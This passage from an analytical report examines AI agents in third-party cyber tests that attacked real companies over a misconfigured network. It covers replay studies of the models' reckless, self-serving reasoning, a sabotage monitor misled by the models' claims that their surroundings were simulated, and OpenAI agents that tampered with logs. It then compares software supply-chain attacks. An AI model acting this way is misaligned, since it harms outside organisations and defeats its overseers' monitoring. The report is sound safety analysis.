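The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, but its general security monitoring happened to catch the agents.

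AISI is an outside tester, like Irregular, but the problem was discovered in three days instead of several months. One reason may be that AISI knew the network was open and watched the traffic leaving it. Another may be that unauthorised actions were far more common, occurring in 8% of AISI's runs compared with about 0.004% of the runs in Anthropic's first search. AISI was also testing only days after OpenAI's disclosure, although it does not say whether this made its staff more alert.

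### Could anyone have noticed from the transcripts?

The facts needed to recognise Anthropic's incidents lay with different parties, as the table shows.

| Party | Network settings | Record of the test | Real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Believed there was no internet access | Kept the transcripts, which it searched from 23 July | Could have looked up the names and addresses in the transcripts |
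| Irregular | Ran the environment but did not know about the open connection | Had logs | Had chosen the fictional name without finding the real company |
| Organisations attacked | Knew nothing of the test | None | Knew their own systems, but the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed |

One explanation is that this division hid the problem. A capture-the-flag transcript is supposed to show a model attacking targets, so a reader who thinks the network is closed will mistake an attack on a real company for part of the exercise. Irregular similarly argues that its logs are full of suspicious activity by design and that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of the attacks a test permits. It says unwanted attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Its tests usually have to be finished within 48 to 72 hours.

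Anthropic's later experiments partly support this. The company ran its released models' cybersecurity filters on the three transcripts from July. The filters would have blocked all three, but they would also have blocked the exercise itself, because they flagged the instructions before the model had done anything.

Anthropic also tried an AI monitor designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Removing the internal research model's reasoning made the monitor flag fewer of its actions. The monitor had caught that incident only because the model eventually wrote that it was harming a real company.

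However, the transcripts contained strong clues. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website and was looking at real users. When Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of the results had probably come from real systems. The clearest evidence is that Anthropic identified the first three incidents in one day, using records it already had. It didn't need Irregular's network settings first, because public web addresses in a transcript are a sign that the network is open.

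The other explanation, that Anthropic had the evidence but had not searched it, therefore fits better. Since at least April, Anthropic had been expanding its monitoring of agents that its own staff use, but it says that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The boundary between the companies may have affected where Anthropic looked, even though it did not take away the evidence. If Anthropic believed its partner had sealed the network, it also had less reason to check for leaks.

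Dividing the work between companies contributed more directly to the fault itself. One company wrote a false statement about a network that another company ran. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before each test that the network is closed. It also wants prompts to use instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims that there is no access. Such an instruction stays valid even if the network is misconfigured.

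When Anthropic reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to an attack on an outside system. All four serious incidents in its 481 million transcripts came from Irregular's exercises. This is the closest thing to a comparison of in-house and outsourced testing within one company, and it suggests that outsourced tests carried more risk. But Irregular's exercises were elaborate attacks that could run for more than a day, and most of the other transcripts came from different kinds of work. Anthropic does not report how many comparable exercises it ran itself.

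OpenAI's record weakens the case that dividing the work was decisive. OpenAI controlled the network, held the transcripts and had its own security team, yet it let the test continue after finding that the agents were communicating in ways nobody had intended. It lacked someone to put the separate findings together.

### Which behaviour was misaligned

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, so they had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

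The September assessment identifies two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. To separate these from the effects of the false instructions, Anthropic replayed edited parts of the transcripts from the first three incidents and watched what the models did next.

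The results for Mythos 5 were the most worrying. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, Anthropic added evidence that the network was real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took unauthorised actions in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. If the false instruction had been the only cause, the added evidence should have changed the model's behaviour. The model did not abandon its original plan until it was told outright in a message that it had reached a live system on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

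Being told it lacked permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour more than evidence that the company was real. It usually acknowledged that the company was real, but in 75% of answers it also said it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which it acted on the company's site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A direct message from the operator reduced the share to zero. A prompt with clear limits might therefore have prevented this incident, although Anthropic still considers it reckless to attack a real company without checking.

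In July, Anthropic reported that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, and called this a possible sign of progress. In later replays from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its original good behaviour may have been luck. But when Anthropic gave the model a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always used it within four steps of losing its target. This suggests that the test design was a large part of why the model otherwise kept going.

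Anthropic also tested how long an explicit limit would remain effective. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the named systems was the latest thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Better instructions from a partner would have helped, but their effect might have faded over a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

These replays have limits. They start from transcripts in which the model had already begun to misbehave, which may make it more likely to continue, and other AI models graded most of the answers. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found weak signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own claims about the simulation. Anthropic considers these signs inconclusive.

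Anthropic's own tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. During development, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which was a faint warning, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable.

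The company now considers this a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned. It made the choice internally, without Irregular, just as OpenAI did when it trusted user ratings over its testers before the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### METR's review of the Anthropic incidents

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers had the same access to internal systems as employees, though that access may be for a different review. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on these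 incidents.

METR also tests models, and METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outside organisations. AISI plans to have METR review its incident as well.

For now, the public account of the Irregular cases comes almost entirely from companies with a stake in how readers divide the blame among the models, the developers and the tester. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check part of its analysis, but not how it decided which transcripts to review before July or whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had raised doubts about the network. Internal messages and review records could show both, and METR may be able to get them from Anthropic.

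## What software supply chains show about late detection

Ordinary software has a longer public record of faults than AI, where public accounts cover only a few years and a handful of companies. Most programs contain components that the seller neither wrote nor read, so a fault introduced far upstream can reach customers under a trusted name. Programmers share many of these components as packages through public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Registries record when a package was uploaded, and researchers can often find out when it was removed. They can therefore measure detection lags, which AI companies rarely publish.

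### SolarWinds and the warning that led nowhere

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office. The spies later added hidden code to Orion's updates, which could let them into the networks of customers who installed the updates. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). The spies broke into the networks of a much smaller group of these customers, including several federal agencies.

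FireEye, a security company that used Orion, exposed the attack after detecting an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020. It later told SolarWinds that Orion was the cause, and on 13 December FireEye went public with *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that FireEye's evidence dated the compromise of Orion to March 2020, about eight months before FireEye detected the intrusion. The first break-in at SolarWinds happened nearly two years before detection.

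Another customer had nearly discovered the hack much earlier. In late May 2020, the US Justice Department noticed that a server running a trial version of Orion was contacting an unfamiliar system online. It called in Microsoft and Mandiant, a security firm FireEye then owned, according to a Wired report quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023). The investigators contacted SolarWinds and named a file they suspected. SolarWinds' engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code, and after some weeks the two sides stopped talking, according to the Wired excerpt in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*.

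A customer saw the signal within about two months and reported it to the one company that could act on it. That company had the source code and the machines that built the product but still did not recognise the problem. Its engineers may have been looking for a mistake in their own source code, but the attackers had inserted their code during the build, the process that turns source code into a finished program.

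The SolarWinds case shows that a serious fault can stay hidden for months while thousands of organisations run the product. It is weaker evidence about the effects of dividing up development, because SolarWinds built Orion itself. The separation in this case was between a seller and its customers, which also exists when an integrated AI developer sells its product.

### XZ Utils and half a second

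XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression programs included in most Linux systems. For years it depended largely on one volunteer. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work and eventually gained the right to publish releases. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given its author control of many servers that accept remote logins.

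Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had no role in XZ Utils. While measuring the database's performance, he noticed that remote logins to his test machine used a surprising amount of processing power and took about half a second longer than before. He also remembered an odd warning from an automated test some weeks earlier. He traced both to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run.

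Packagers at Fedora, one of those distributions, saw symptoms before Freund did. They ran into errors caused by the backdoor and reported them upstream, as a downstream company should. The report went to the attacker, Jia Tan, who worked with them to get rid of the errors.

The XZ Utils case supports the idea that dividing development work brings in people with their own reasons to examine the software. Freund cared about a half-second delay because he was measuring something else, and he could trace the cause because the code was public. A hospital that noticed something odd about its AI assistant could not trace the fault into the vendor's data this way. The case also gives little reason for optimism about outsiders in general, because many people ran the test versions during those five weeks and only one investigated the delay.

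### How long malicious packages stay online

Two famous cases cannot show how long detection typically takes. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) compared the upload dates of 174 malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019 with the dates of the first public warnings. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) instead measured how long accidental security flaws in npm packages take to become public.

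| Source | What it covers | Time measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm and colleagues | 174 malicious packages | Upload to public warning | Median 67 days, mean 209, longest 1,216 |
| Santos-Grueiro | 41 malicious releases of 15 existing packages | Time online | Median 3.1 hours, longest known 2.5 days |
| *Original Sin of npm* | Accidental flaws in npm packages | First flawed release to publication | Median about 71 months |

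The fall from 67 days to 3.1 hours cannot be credited to better detection alone, because the two samples contain different kinds of package. In the older sample, 61% of the packages imitated the name of a popular package so that people who mistyped it would install the imitation. Such a package may have few users. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, attackers took over packages that people already used, some of them very popular. Santos-Grueiro also found these cases through public write-ups, which over-represent attacks that somebody noticed.

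Two PyPI cases show how much the number of users can affect how quickly malware is found. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package for calling AI models from many companies. According to PyPI's incident report (2026), the first warning came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. PyPI received 13 reports from users, and the malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times before the block. By contrast, a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, according to *CHASE* (2026). It had 37,100 downloads, or about 28 a day.

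Registries now act fast once someone reports malware. PyPI (2025) says it handled 66% of that year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. These times are measured from the report, so they leave out the period before anyone noticed the malware. Removing a package from the registry also doesn't remove every copy. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a scan that found more than 4,500 malicious packages on the main mirrors, which are copies of PyPI run by other organisations.

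### Whether more readers find faults sooner

*Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) concluded from internet traffic records that a large user base can help get malicious packages removed in good time. Yet a fifth of the malware it found had stayed up for over 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads. The registry data support a narrower claim than the one open-source programmers have long made, that bugs come to light when enough people can read the code. Most users never read a package's code, but they notice when it does something strange on their machines.

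Accidental flaws are a better test of whether people find problems by reading code, since a flaw may have no visible effect until someone exploits it. Anyone can inspect the source code of most npm packages, yet the median flaw took nearly six years to become public. Critical flaws took about as long as minor ones. The six-year figure overstates the time to discovery where someone knew of a flaw before publishing it, but npm allows reported flaws to stay private for at most 45 days, a small fraction of that time.

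None of these studies compares similar packages with more and fewer readers, so the evidence is indirect. Still, the contrast between detection within hours and detection after years suggests that the number of people who could look matters less than whether anything prompts them to. The formula for independent checks gives the chance of detection if every company checks, but most people with access to a package's code don't check it.

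For the hospital assistant, this means publishing the clinicians' answers would not by itself expose the slant. Someone would have to read them with side effects in mind.

### What a buyer can check

Software companies have developed three main defences against faults from upstream, and AI companies are starting to borrow them.

A bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. When researchers publish a warning about a component, a buyer can search its lists to find which products contain it. These lists would have helped a company find every machine with the bad version of XZ Utils on 29 March, but not on 28 March, because no one had published a warning yet. Companies already use tools that match components against known flaws, but the results can be hard to use. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports a meeting of ten practitioners from eight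 companies, who described a constant stream of alerts and scanners that gave different results.

A signed build record lets a buyer check where a file came from. On npm and PyPI it works roughly like this:

1. A project sets up an automated process that builds its releases.
2. When the process runs, it receives a short-lived certificate that names the project's code repository.
3. It signs a statement that links this identity to the finished file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
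4. The buyer's software computes the hash again, checks the signature and confirms that the repository is the expected one.

A file that an attacker uploads by hand with a stolen password will usually lack a signed record, but many other packages lack one too. Among npm packages with regular releases, Santos-Grueiro found signed records for 51% of popular packages and 26% of randomly chosen ones. On PyPI, 17% of uploads in 2025 had one.

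Santos-Grueiro also tested how useful the records are in practice. The package installer pnpm has an optional rule that rejects a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. The rule caught 17 of the 41 malicious releases when replayed on them. The other 24 belonged to packages that had never published such evidence, so the rule had nothing to compare them with. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding their own evidence, because it checks only that the evidence exists. The rule also blocked the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because a maintainer had once published a security fix by hand.

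Malicious code can also come with genuine records. In a separate count of npm attacks, Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions published through the projects' own approved processes. The SolarWinds updates likewise carried the company's valid signature.

Refusing to install anything less than a day old is a much simpler precaution, and it did better on the same 41 releases, where it would have kept out 36. PyPI recommends such a delay and uses three days as its example. But waiting helps only if somebody else finds the fault in the meantime, such as the security researchers who scan PyPI or users who didn't wait. Those who wait are free-riding, as in the volunteer's dilemma, and this works tolerably well here because some people scan packages as their job. Waiting a day, or a month, before adopting a new medical model would achieve little unless someone spent that time testing it for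 slanted answers.

The third defence is the reproducible build. If the same source code always produces exactly the same program, an independent party can build it again and compare hashes. A mismatch means something other than the source code got into one of the copies. The practitioners at the 2025 meeting said that many teams want reproducible builds but few manage them consistently, and that they aren't enough on their own.

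The table applies each defence to the two attacks and to the slanted medical answers.

| Defence | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Slanted medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Finds affected customers after the discovery | Finds affected systems after the discovery | Finds other products trained on the same answers, if the list includes datasets |
| Signature or signed build record | Passes, because the company signed the update itself | The signature was genuine, because an authorised maintainer made the release | Passes, because the real vendor and the real firm did the work |
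| Reproducible build | Would probably have shown a mismatch | Shows a mismatch only if the tester starts from the public code history, which lacked part of the backdoor | Nothing to find, because honest training on the same answers gives the same slant |

The last column reflects what the three defences look for more than how well they work. All three look for a difference between what a supplier meant to ship and what it shipped, and the hospital example contains no such difference. The vendor could sign its answers and the medical firm could sign its derivative, and every signature would be valid. A signature can prove where a model came from, but not how it behaves. Comparing a derivative with its base model comes closer to describing behaviour, because it shows what the fine-tuning changed.

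### What does not carry over to trained models

AI systems also contain a great deal of ordinary software, to which findings about software supply chains apply directly. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled an example system from 48 open-source projects that companies are known to use, covering everything from data collection to serving. These projects depend directly on 4,664 packages. Including the packages that those packages need in turn, the total is 11,508, with about 392 million lines of code. For every line in the 48 projects, their dependencies add nearly four more. The example is meant to be representative, so a real company's system could be much smaller.

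Cesarano and Monperrus give four reasons why the usual checks fail on trained models. The first is that training the same model twice on the same machines gives different parameters, because tiny rounding differences build up over millions of steps. A mismatch between two runs therefore doesn't prove tampering. A hash still shows that nobody has altered a file since its release, but an attacker who controlled the training machines could plant a backdoor and produce a model with valid records.

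A software package lists the versions of other packages it needs, and the installer enforces that list. Nothing similar ties a system prompt to the model it was written for, so a company can change the model and keep a prompt that no longer suits it. If the model sits behind an API, the provider may change it without telling anyone, and the customer may be unable to return to the old version.

Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that ordinary software fails with an error message, while an AI system keeps returning plausible answers. They describe an assistant that gets worse during two weeks in which its document search, a safety filter and the system prompt all changed. Its dashboards show normal speed and few errors, so the team may learn of the decline only from complaints, and then can't tell which change caused it. Claude's serving faults and the Claude Code case fit this description well.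 But the contrast is overstated for deliberate attacks, since ordinary software can also keep working after it is compromised. Orion kept managing networks throughout 2020, and XZ Utils kept compressing files.

The fourth reason is that a model can descend from several other models and datasets at once, and nobody keeps a full record of its ancestry. In December 2023, Stanford researchers identified 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion captioned images. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but no system linked the dataset to its descendants, so there was no automatic way to find them all.

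Some of this is fixable. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using ordinary hash checks for steps with a predictable result, such as cleaning the data or compressing the finished model, and relying on signed records only for training. They would also label every answer with the versions of the model, prompt and filter that produced it. In the hospital case, these labels would let the medical firm see whether the omissions began with a particular version of the derivative, but they wouldn't help anyone notice the omissions.

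### Warnings that do not travel

A fault can keep spreading after someone has found and published it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) takes 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security company's scanner had flagged and searches for them in public code, in other models' descriptions and in applications. Most of the flags it examines in detail concern files that could run hidden code on the computer that loads them.

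Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22%) appeared in code across 5,040 projects. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 derivatives, which users had downloaded almost 23,000 times. Another 1,239 applications on Hugging Face referred to a flagged model. One model that judges whether a text is positive or negative appeared in 449 projects and had 24 derivatives, only four of which had switched to a safer file format.

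Nguyen and colleagues also looked for common patterns in 1,156 code files that use flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of the model's origin or its hash. This method finds only what many files have in common, so it could have missed a few developers who did check. Programmers have tools that warn them when they use a version of an ordinary package with a known flaw, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. The warning appears only on the model's own page, which someone who uses a derivative or an application may never visit.

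These numbers measure exposure, not harm. The most frequently used flagged model is a dummy that Hugging Face made for automated tests, and a project can mention a model without loading it. Nguyen and colleagues did not ask developers whether they had seen the warnings. The flags also have nothing to do with misalignment. But a warning about dangerous code is about as clear as a warning can be, because a scanner can point to the file. If developers miss or ignore such warnings, they would probably also miss or ignore a note that a medical model plays down side effects.

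### Faults that nobody hides

The attackers behind SolarWinds and XZ Utils worked hard to avoid notice, as many ordinary attackers do. Ohm and colleagues found that 49% of the malicious packages they studied disguised their code and 41% checked for a condition, such as running on a particular system, before doing anything. Accidental misalignment has no author with a reason to hide it. The vendor in the hospital example would hand over the clinicians' answers if someone asked, and nobody would have altered the logs. In this respect, an accidental fault would be easier to detect than the software record suggests.

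But attackers also leave traces that accidents don't, because malicious code eventually has to do something the computer's owner never agreed to, such as copying passwords or contacting a strange server. Security teams know to look for that. The Justice Department saw odd network traffic, and Freund saw wasted processing time. A slanted answer from an AI model uses the usual connection, takes the usual time and breaks no security rule, and the doctor who reads it has no correct version to compare it with.

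Without an attacker, the cause is probably easier to find once someone looks, but people are also probably less likely to look. The 3.1 hours that a hijacked package typically lasts is therefore a poor guide to how long accidental misalignment would last. The years that accidental flaws survive in public code are a closer match, but a rough one, because a flaw can sit unused in a program, whereas a slanted assistant gives bad answers every week and people have more chances to notice. The comparison also fails if the model conceals what it is doing, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to tamper with logs. Detection would then involve an opponent again, but one that works inside the product and needs no stolen password.

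None of these studies also measures how long similar faults last in software that a single company wrote and kept to itself, where outsiders could not have dated them. Ohm and colleagues point out that a product with hundreds of outside components offers attackers many more ways in than one written entirely in-house, but this concerns how often faults get in rather than how long they last.
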